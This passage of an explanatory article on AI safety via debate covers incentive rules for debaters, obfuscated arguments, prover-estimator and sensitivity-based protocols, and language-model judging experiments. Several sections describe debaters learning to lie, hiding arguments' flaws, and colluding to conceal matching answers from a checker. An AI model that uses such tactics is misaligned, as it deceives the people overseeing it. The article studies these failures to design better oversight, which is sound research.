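| 0.05 | 98% | 3.5% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | almost none | 88% |

A large bonus produces many usable debates but also many false answers, so Shah proposed phasing the bonus out during training. The last column shows how small it has to become. A bonus of 0.05 does little harm when T wins 60% of debates, but with a closer near miss, the network still gives the wrong answer 40% of the time.

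*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) studied a similar method in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, and in several small matrix games. The learning algorithm pulls each player towards a reference strategy. If that strategy chooses every action with equal probability, the pull has the same effect as an entropy bonus. With a fixed reference that was not an equilibrium, play stopped short of equilibrium, and the two players together could still have gained 0.08 to 0.25 by switching to their best replies. Play approaches an equilibrium as the pull weakens to zero.

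Instead of weakening the pull, one can reset the reference to the current strategy from time to time, as the standard version of the algorithm does. In Leal's games, resetting from a random initial reference reduced the possible gain to about 0.001 or less. In the crash example with *b* = 0.1, each reset would multiply the odds of T over N by about 7.4. A debater that started at even odds would say T 88% of the time after the first round, 98% after the second and 99.8% after the third. Two of the matrix games did not converge until Leal made the learning steps smaller, and a large network might be even harder to tune.

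When both debaters give the same false answer, the bonus helps them move away from it. If the network says N 99% of the time, a bonus of 0.1 raises its incentive to say T more often, from 0.2 to about 0.66. But the bonus rewards any departure from N, including a worse answer or a new wording. On open-ended questions, rewording N may be the easiest way to earn the bonus, unless a checker first groups texts that mean the same thing.

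The bonus also can't correct a judge who prefers the wrong answer. If N beats T by 0.2, a network with a bonus of 0.1 answers T 12% of the time, and that share falls to zero as the bonus does. Discarding matches and importance sampling have the same limitation, because they produce more debates between T and N without changing which answer wins.

### A fine for matching

A blunter way to get different answers is to fine both debaters whenever they match. Shah did not propose this, but it shows what can go wrong when a rule pushes both debaters apart. With a fine of 1, the payoffs in the crash example are as follows, with the row debater's payoff first in each pair:

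| | Opponent says T | Opponent says N |
|---|---|---|
| Debater says T | −1, −1 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| Debater says N | −0.2, +0.2 | −1, −1 |

The two payoffs add up to −2 when the answers match and to zero when they differ, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Both debaters now want to avoid a match, even if one of them has to lie.

If one debater says T and the other says N, neither gains by changing its answer. The one who says N loses 0.2 on average but would lose 1 by switching to T. The one who says T would also lose 1 by switching. This gives two equilibria, and in each a different debater always lies.

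There is also an equilibrium in which both debaters randomise. Let *n* be the probability that the opponent says N:

- Saying T earns −(1 − *n*) + 0.2*n* = −1 + 1.2*n*.
- Saying N earns −0.2(1 − *n*) − *n* = −0.2 − 0.8*n*.

These are equal when *n* = 0.4, so each debater says N 40% of the time. Their answers still match 52% of the time, and each debater loses 0.52 on average. Without a fine, both would always say T and lose nothing.

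The equilibrium that training reaches depends on whether the network can distinguish the two roles. If it answers the same way in both, it settles at 40% N, because T earns a higher expected reward when N is more common than that, and N does when it is less common. Two debaters that learn separately tend to drift away from this balance. As soon as one answers N slightly more than 40% of the time, the other does better by always answering T, and then the first does better by always answering N. A single network could do the same if its prompt specifies which debater it is. The system's answer to a user would then depend on the role the prompt assigns.

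A smaller fine can be harmless. If the fine is *c*, saying T instead of N gains 0.2 + *c* against an opponent who says N, and 0.2 − *c* against one who says T. T is therefore better in both cases if *c* is below 0.2. If *c* is above 0.2, then in the equilibrium where both debaters randomise, each says N with probability (*c* − 0.2)/(2*c*).

| Fine | Gain from saying T if the opponent says N | Gain from saying T if the opponent says T | How often each says N if both behave alike |
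|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 25% |
| 1 | +1.2 | −0.8 | 40% |

So the fine must be smaller than the true answer's margin over its nearest rival, which a designer rarely knows. If T beats a near miss N only 51% of the time, the margin is 0.02, and a fine of 0.1 would make each debater say N 40% of the time. The same fine does no harm in the original example.

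A fine works best when the shared answer is false. If both debaters say N, a fine of 1 makes switching to T six times as valuable. If both say T, the same fine rewards a debater for switching to a lie, because it depends only on whether the answers match. Developers could start with a high fine and remove it later, much like the entropy bonus, but they would have to remove it before the network learned to lie in one of its roles.

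Demski feared that both debaters would lie. That doesn't happen in this example, because the only possible answers are T and N, so two different answers must include the true one. It could happen with more possible answers. Suppose the correct probability that a bridge needs repairs is 80%, and the debaters are fined unless their answers are at least ten percentage points apart. They might settle on 75% and 85%, which are both wrong.

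The fine also gives the debaters a common interest in hiding a match. If both say T in different words and the checker misses the match, both avoid the fine. Neither has any reason to tell the judge, whereas in a zero-sum game one debater would usually gain by exposing a trick that helps the other.

### What later experiments did instead

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters under each of these rules and compared the results. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem of matching answers by changing who answers. In 2026, a team that trained language models on competition mathematics found that two debaters free to choose their answers often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details, so the team switched to a debate about a single answer. Kenton and colleagues also let only one debater answer, so matches can't arise.

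Elasky and colleagues let a critic either agree or disagree with a proposed answer, so both debaters can win or both can lose. They tested this without training the models. For future training, they have described a rule that gives zero reward when the two agree, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose. Unlike the fine above, this would punish only shared mistakes. But the rule requires someone to recognise that the shared answer is wrong, and a judge may miss the mistake if neither debater argues against it.

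The later image experiments, in which the judge saw four of a picture's 36 squares, tested another way to discourage uninformative matches. The first debater names a digit, both debaters choose squares to reveal, and then the second debater names its digit. The second debater may still name the same digit, but it can no longer guarantee a draw by copying at the start. Both debaters therefore have a reason to reveal useful squares, the first to support its digit and the second to make the judge rate another digit higher.

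When each debater revealed two squares and the judge saw only the squares, this rule raised the judge's accuracy from 58% to 88%. But the first debater's own digit, which is the answer a user would get, was right 88% of the time, compared with 94% when the second debater had to name its digit early. When the judge also saw the named digits, the first debater was right about 94% of the time under both rules.

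## Only the first debater answers, and the second tests the claim

Most theorems about debate concern a version of the game in which only the first debater, Alice, answers the question, so the game needs no tie rule. The second debater, Bob, argues that her answer is wrong. In the crash example, he can defeat the near miss N by showing that line N worked correctly on the bad value it received, even if he doesn't know where that value came from. Alice's best answer depends only on which claims she can defend.

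### Counting the primes up to 100

There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, with 15 in the lower half. The 15 is correct, so she has to defend a count of 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob disputes that half, and the splitting continues as in the earlier debate about the primes below a million. The moves below are invented, but they follow the rules that Irving and colleagues set out.

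| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 up to 88, 3 above | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 up to 94, 1 above | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 up to 91, 0 above | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 90, 1 above | 91 |

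Alice has ended up claiming that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. Hiding the error in a number that looks prime did not help her, because Bob's choices led the judge to that number.

Every wrong total fails in the same way, so 26 is no safer than 60, although near misses do well when the judge is unreliable. If Alice says 25, she can justify whichever half Bob disputes. To defeat a wrong total, Bob has to know the true count for each half. If he had disputed the lower half in the first row, Alice would have won with a false total.

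### The answer as an opening move

The prime-counting debate illustrates a general theorem about which questions a debate can decide. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the question's length. Without debaters, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If Alice may send it one message, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. If Bob may then reply, it can answer questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts *x*?"

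In that formula, *x* is Alice's answer and *y* is Bob's objection. Alice has to open with an *x* that survives every *y*, as she did with her destination in the vacation question. With more rounds, the formula lengthens to "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every further reply," and so on.

Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfect play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It includes counting primes and finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof takes two lines because complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a polynomial-length chain of moves and replies.

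In the theorem itself, Alice always argues for "yes", and which debater wins shows the answer. She can also be allowed to choose between "yes" and "no", because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem. She then has a winning defence exactly when she chooses the true answer.

The judge needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down every intermediate result of a calculation and Bob points to one that does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two inputs. If the calculation has about a million steps, the pointer is 20 bits long, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. The paper proves that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length,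 for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. A debate over how many primes have up to 100 digits would take about 333 rounds, which the judge can manage. But Bob has to know the true counts, and computing them would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite. They present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

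### Lies that nobody can locate

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is lying. As in an example from Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, Alice argues that the number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

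Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They think an honest debater could discredit this one by explaining that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they also built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and could not tell these apart from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater asserts a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were true, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, then repeats the process. After many repetitions, some of the subclaims are almost certainly false, but even the debater who chose them doesn't know which.

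A judge who checks one step of an obfuscated argument will almost always find it correct, just as they would with a long honest argument. If the judge trusts arguments that pass this check, Alice can defend "prime" as easily as "not prime", so the debate gives her no reason to tell the truth. If the judge distrusts them, some true answers can't be defended. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could have verified in full.

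One response is to make Alice write out the full argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires every step to be one a person could check. Bob then names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the argument has no unexplained part that could hide a flaw.

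The judge's verdicts may also be uncertain. In one example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because she predicts that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters. With verdicts of this kind, the theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of debates. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

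The drawback is the length of the argument. An AI system might reach a conclusion in a few steps that only it understands. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check may be far too long for the system to produce. Prime counting avoids this problem by exploring only one branch of the argument, but a debater can exploit that restriction with an obfuscated argument.

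### Bob answers with a probability

Prover-estimator debate keeps the branching argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced it in 2025 and was revised in July 2026. Alice, the prover, answers "yes" or "no". Bob, the estimator, replies with the probability that the answer is yes. Alice then splits her claim into subclaims, Bob gives a probability for each, and Alice chooses which subclaim to examine next. To gain from Bob's mistakes, she has to say whether his probability is too high or too low.

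This shifts the burden of finding an error. Suppose Alice defends a falsehood with four subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each one a 75% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says that Bob's probability is too low, she has a 75% chance of picking a true subclaim and gaining 0.25, and a 25% chance of picking the false one and losing 0.75. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never located the flaw.

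The full scoring rule depends on the depth, *d*, which is how many times Alice splits a claim, and the stability parameter, *ρ*, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If the probability of each subclaim is wrong by at most *ε*, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most *ρε*. The 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by applying this condition to each subclaim's overall probability, instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

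Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of six studies support it, and four do. If one of those four were flawed, only three would be left, which is not a majority. Bob could therefore deny that the drug works by claiming that exactly one of the four is flawed, with each equally likely to be the flawed one. He would give each of the four a 75% probability of being sound, an error of only 0.25, but his error about the drug would be 1. The stability parameter is the ratio of these errors, 1/0.25 = 4.

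Now let *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 2, so that each study is itself split into six checks in the same way. The debate has four sources of reward:

- **The first answer.** A computer draws a random "yes" or "no", using Bob's probability for "yes". If the result matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/4³ = 1/64.
- **The first split.** The computer draws truth values for the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the main claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she earns 1/16 of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
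- **The second split.** The same comparison takes place for the subclaim that Alice chose, with a weight of 1/4.
- **The judge's verdict.** The judge decides whether the last remaining claim is true, and the comparison with Bob's probability has a weight of 1.

Suppose Alice truthfully says "yes", answers every subclaim correctly and always picks the one where Bob is furthest from the truth. The next table gives her average reward for three ways Bob might play. These figures follow from the scoring rule but are not in the paper.

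| Source of reward | Bob agrees throughout | Bob denies the claim but admits the subclaims | Bob denies the claim and stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |
| First split | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Second split | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's verdict | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Total | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

In the last column, Bob gives each supporting study a probability of 3/4. To stay consistent, he gives each relevant check a probability of 15/16, and the judge's verdict shows the remaining error of 1/16. Bob does best by agreeing with a true claim, and Alice still earns 1/64.

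Without that small payment, Alice would have little reason to prefer the truth. Against an honest Bob, she would score zero whether she gave a true answer that he accepted or a false one that neither of them could settle. If Alice answers "yes" when the truth is "no", an honest Bob gives "yes" a probability of zero, so the random draw can't match her answer and she loses the payment.

### What the Stackelberg result guarantees

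The main result is that in Stackelberg equilibria where Alice commits first, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε* for any small *ε* that satisfies three conditions. First, for all but a tiny share of questions, Alice must have a strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim. Second, her argument must be stable on all but an equally tiny share of questions. Third, neither debater can gain more than a tiny amount by playing better.

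"Tiny" means at most *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) in each case. To guarantee more than 95% accuracy, *ε* has to be 0.01, so with *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 2, each of the first two conditions may fail on at most one question in 6,400, and debaters could gain at most about 0.00016 by changing strategy. The proof requires these conditions. Real training might work under looser ones, but no experiment has yet shown this.

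Alice's honest strategy works against any Bob, but Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The proof constructs it by repeatedly looking for ways Alice could tell Bob's probabilities from the truth and adjusting them until she can't. Developers could not run this procedure, because it requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, as long as she uses few subclaims at a time. In the bound on Bob's size, each additional subclaim multiplies the largest factor by eight. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

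Developers can therefore judge how well training worked from Alice's average payoff, without knowing the true answers. An honest Alice with stable arguments earns at least 1/64. If she is right on only 80% of questions, a well-trained Bob can limit her average to about 0.8/64, or 1/80. An average near 1/64 is thus evidence that she is nearly always right. A lower average may mean that she gives false answers or that the true answers have no stable arguments, and developers should not rely on her in either case. The test can fail if Bob is poorly trained, because Alice can then earn just as much with false answers.

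Some true answers still cannot be defended. If a proof has 100 steps and every step must be right, Bob can call each step 99% likely and still be certain that the conclusion is false. The stability parameter is then 100. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), argued that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. In those examples, it was hard to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that the question needs more experiments. He also said that the two debaters must have similar knowledge, because a much stronger Alice could hide flaws that Bob would not suspect.

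### A critic who picks a subclaim at random

In 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler procedure. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she also says whether each one is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can check a single claim.

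The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability parameter. For the six studies it is again 4. If Alice says that four of them support the drug when there is no majority, at least one of the four must not support it. Without knowing anything about the studies, Bob can pick one of the four at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false subclaim.

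If the sensitivity is at most *ρ* at each of *d* splits, a false answer loses a debate with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 2, that is 1 in 16, so a false answer loses at least one of 47 debates with a probability of about 95%. Alice never loses a debate if she is honest, can answer every subclaim, and makes arguments that are not too sensitive, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer.

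Under these conditions, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice against any opponent. Bob uses the same procedure against every Alice, so training doesn't have to keep adapting him to her latest strategy. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. The Stackelberg result, by contrast, allows a small share of wrong answers, which could be on any questions, and a dishonest Alice might prefer to be wrong on the important ones.

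In prime counting, a Bob who knew the true counts would win every time, but this approach has him choose at random. Both halves of a count must be right, so every split has a sensitivity of 2. A range of 100 numbers can need up to seven splits, so Bob's random choices are only guaranteed a 1 in 128 chance of exposing a false total. He would do about as well testing numbers at random. The paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts. With two splits that each have a sensitivity of at least 4, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 15 verdicts.

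Bob only has to do a calculation and draw a random number, so he may not be needed at all. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. One of them covers calculations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgments are wrong, a property closely related to low sensitivity.

### When the truth is too close to call

Honesty stops being the best strategy if the true answer is too sensitive. Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a theory, and exactly 50 do. The judge can check any one paper, and the sensitivity limit is 4. If Alice reports the 50 papers truthfully, the sensitivity is 50, because an error about any one of them would change the answer. That is over the limit, so she loses at once.

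Alice can get under the limit by exaggerating. If she says that 66 papers support the theory, 17 of those 66 claims would have to be wrong to change the answer, so the sensitivity falls to 66/17, or about 3.9. Sixteen of the claims are false, and Bob finds one 24% of the time. She could also answer "no" and say that only 33 papers support the theory. The sensitivity is the same, but 17 of her 66 claims that a paper doesn't support the theory are false, so Bob finds one 26% of the time.

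| What Alice says | Is her answer right? | How often she wins one debate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, 50 papers support it | Yes | 0% |
| Yes, 66 papers support it | Yes | 76% |
| No, only 33 papers support it | No | 74% |

The right answer is only slightly better for Alice than the wrong one, and she has to lie about the evidence in both cases. Repeating the debate would soon expose the lie, whichever answer she chose. This example, which is not from the paper, shows that the protocol can reward an exaggerated case over an honest one when the evidence is close. It does not contradict the paper's theorem, which applies only if Alice has an argument with low sensitivity. Letting Alice answer "too close to call" would help if the judge could check that claim as well.

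### Debaters who have to learn the judge's habits

The guarantees so far also assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from the verdicts. In one of its examples, there is a single yes-or-no question, and Alice can choose between two arguments. One makes the judge give the true verdict whatever Bob says, and the other makes the judge adopt Bob's view.

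Suppose Alice starts with the false answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time if she chooses at random. If Bob agrees with her, the judge approves and she never changes her answer. Bob can learn to agree if training only minimises the number of debates he loses in the worst case. He would lose every debate against a perfect Alice anyway, so all his strategies are equally good by that standard.

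The remedy is to penalise Bob only for losing debates that he could have won. He then always disagrees with Alice, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the true answer. But in another example from Lechner and colleagues, Alice is still wrong in half of all debates in the worst case under this scoring, whereas debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. They suggest that researchers should also consider training debaters to cooperate.

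### True answers that are not the best answers

All these theorems concern claims that are either true or false. If the judge asks where to go on vacation, Alice could answer that Alaska is pleasant in summer. Bob can't refute this because it is true, but her answer doesn't show that the judge should go there instead of Bali. When both debaters answer, Bob can say "Bali". When he just tests Alice's claim, he can use Bali against her only if she has claimed that no destination is better than Alaska.

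A designer could treat every answer as a claim that no other answer is better. This works if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can compare any two destinations. But with 1,000 other destinations, the claim is like a proof with 1,000 steps, because a single exception makes it false. Its sensitivity is 1,000, so a protocol with a limit of 4 would reject Alice's answer even if it were the best one. A claim that a good destination exists is much easier to defend, since one example is enough.

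Some open-ended questions avoid this problem because a direct test can identify the right answer. In the crash example, Alice doesn't have to rule out every other line if the program runs correctly once she changes line T. No comparable test exists for the best holiday, the best essay or the best government policy.

The rules could instead require only a valid answer. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, Alice proposes a solution, such as a plan for finding out whether caffeine improves learning, and then defends it. She wins with any plan whose justification survives Bob's objections. If ten plans would survive, she has no reason to choose the best, and she may prefer the one with the least to attack. In the crash example, "the mistake is somewhere in the first 900 lines" might be true and easy to defend but of little use.

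*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends separate roles for open-ended tasks too, with one debater proposing a solution and defending its correctness. A designer could try to encourage quality by having Alice also rate her answer, for example "at least 8 out of 10", and rewarding her more for higher ratings that survive Bob's objections. She would then look for the best answer she could defend. None of the theorems cover such a reward, and its success would depend heavily on how reliably the judge could tell an 8 from a 7.

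Barnes and Christiano had a related problem in their human debates, because people often disagreed about whether a statement counted as true. They changed the rules so that the judge decides which of two answers is better. This lets a debater beat a true but unhelpful answer with a more useful one, but it returns to having both debaters answer, so the designer has to decide what happens when they agree.

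## Language-model debates with a bound opponent and with a free critic

If the first debater gives a true answer, the second has nothing true to say against it. Two language-model experiments handled this differently. Google DeepMind's 2024 experiment required the second debater to defend the other answer anyway. A 2026 experiment let it agree, and the judge could then rule that both debaters were right. Neither experiment trained the debaters on the game, so the results show how judges respond to such debates, not which answers the debaters would learn to give.

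### An opponent who has to disagree

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call their version open debate. Each question has two possible answers, one of them correct. One debater picks an answer, and the other has to defend the alternative. In a separate setup used for comparison, a single adviser picks an answer and defends it while the judge asks questions.

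The questions came from nine tasks, 128 from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked that the passages they quoted were in it. In five closed tasks, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the adviser. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have long since overtaken all four.

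The team made open debates out of ones it had already run with assigned sides, as in the digit experiment. It looked up which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked the question directly, and treated the debater who had defended that answer as the one who chose. The chosen answer is therefore the one the model thought was right, which may differ from the one it would expect to win with, so the choice was not really a move in the game. The chosen answer was correct on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images.

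A single adviser convinced judges about equally well when it had chosen the right answer and when it had chosen the wrong one. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges did somewhat worse if its choice was right and much better if it was wrong.

This did not make the judges more accurate overall. On the questions with an article, they did better with the adviser. On the other questions, the weaker judges did too, while the strongest judge did about equally well either way. Most choices were right, so a judge could do well by accepting them. On the closed questions, 84% of choices were right, so a judge who lost one percentage point of accuracy on the right choices had to gain more than five points on the wrong ones to make up for it.

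Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what training would reward, though. A debater has a reason to prefer right answers only if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. The following numbers are invented, except for the 84% of choices that are right:

| | Accepts right choices | Accepts wrong choices | Judge's accuracy | Advantage of a right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with an adviser | 95% | 95% | 81% | 0 points |
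| Judge with an opponent | 80% | 50% | 75% | 30 points |

The judge with an adviser is more accurate, but gives the adviser no incentive to be right. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that training an adviser on a weak judge's approval could reinforce the adviser's mistakes, and that open debate is less likely to do so.

The drawback is that the opponent defends a false answer whenever the first debater is right, which happened on 84% of the closed questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had been trained to be honest, among other things, and Kenton and colleagues point out that this may have made it worse at lying. An opponent trained to win might talk judges out of more right answers.

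The team also read 24 debates on closed questions in which the strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that suited its answer.

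### A critic who may agree

Kenton's team suggested a further version in which both debaters could argue for the same answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment that moves toward this, partly on Kenton's advice. The first debater writes its own solution to a problem instead of choosing between two answers. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

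Since both debaters can win, the game isn't zero-sum. The researchers had first let both debaters propose solutions, but gave this up because a debater scored only on its own answer has no incentive to engage with the other one.

The first results, from May 2026, cover code and logic. The code problems came from programming competitions, and hidden tests showed whether a solution worked. The logic problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and solution.

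The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 61% of the logic problems, so a judge who approved all its solutions would be right 61% of the time without checking any. To calculate macro-F1, let *c* be the number of times the judge correctly gives a particular verdict and *e* its total number of errors. The F1 score for that verdict is

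2*c* / (2*c* + *e*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge who approves everything scores about 0.76 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of 0.38.

The next table shows how this works for one of the code experiments, in which Qwen3.5-122B wrote the solutions and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged them. The counts are scaled to 1,000 solutions.

| | Single adviser | With a critic |
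|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 702 | 703 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 103 | 176 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The judge approved 95% of correct solutions with or without the critic, but it approved 61% of wrong solutions without the critic and 33% with it. The advantage in approval rate of a correct solution over a wrong one therefore rose from 34 to 62 percentage points.

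This difference between the two approval rates is called Youden's J. It is zero for a judge who guesses, however often the judge says "incorrect". This matters because one commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because debate makes judges reject more often. Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with Youden's J, and the improvements remained.

Debate beat the single adviser clearly in three of the five pairings:

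| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, adviser | Macro-F1, critic | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 0.77 | 0.91 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

Part of the larger Qwen pair's gain came from instructing the judge to be sceptical and look for counterexamples. Without these instructions, the judge did better with the single adviser and about as well as before with the critic, so the gain shrank from 14 points to 7. When the researchers kept the instructions but replaced the judge with the larger Qwen model, the gain was only 3 points. A critic adds less when the judge can already assess solutions well.

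The comparison with an adviser can also make debate look better than it is. In June, the researchers added olympiad mathematics and included judges who saw only the solution, without any speeches. Debate beat the adviser for the gpt-oss pair, 0.75 to 0.68, but the judge also scored 0.75 with the solution alone. With that pair, the adviser had talked the judge into wrong answers, and debate only avoided this harm. For the larger Qwen pair, debate scored 0.69, the solution alone 0.64, and the adviser 0.54.

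### Objections that the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues attribute the gains to a critic that outperforms the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did alone, so it could not help the judge much.

One code problem gives a number of points, *n*, and asks for a tree, a branching diagram that connects them, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including the point itself. The first debater's program treated any total below *n* as impossible, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tested the examples from the problem statement, which all worked, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three points and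 a total of 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In another problem, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for zero in the program. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection and approved the program.

To find out how common such behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts. In the three pairings that benefited, judges had checked the solution for themselves in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% with an adviser to 31% with a critic, and for the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. No person has confirmed these labels, but moderate labelling errors would not explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss.

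Even judges who check may rely on the critic more than these figures suggest. On the code problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably also harder for the judge, which would explain some of the gap. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is largely "just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

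The arguments that followed the critic's first message made hardly any difference. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and this first message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. In the 2024 experiment, cutting debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference. The long exchanges that narrow a dispute to a single step, as in the prime-counting debate, have not yet proved useful to these judges. Debaters trained to win might make better use of them.

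### What agreement tells the judge

A bound opponent objects to every answer, so the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. A free critic's decision to agree or object is itself evidence. In the crash example, a critic that understands the program and says what it thinks would agree with the true answer, T, and object to the near miss, N. The judge could then pick the right answer without following either side's argument.

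The critics' verdicts in the 2026 experiment show how strong this evidence was. The percentages below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong verdicts.

| Debater and critic | Task | Solutions that are correct | Correct when the critic agrees | Correct when the critic objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 61% | 74% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 63% | 88% | 3% |
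| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 74% | 91% | 15% |
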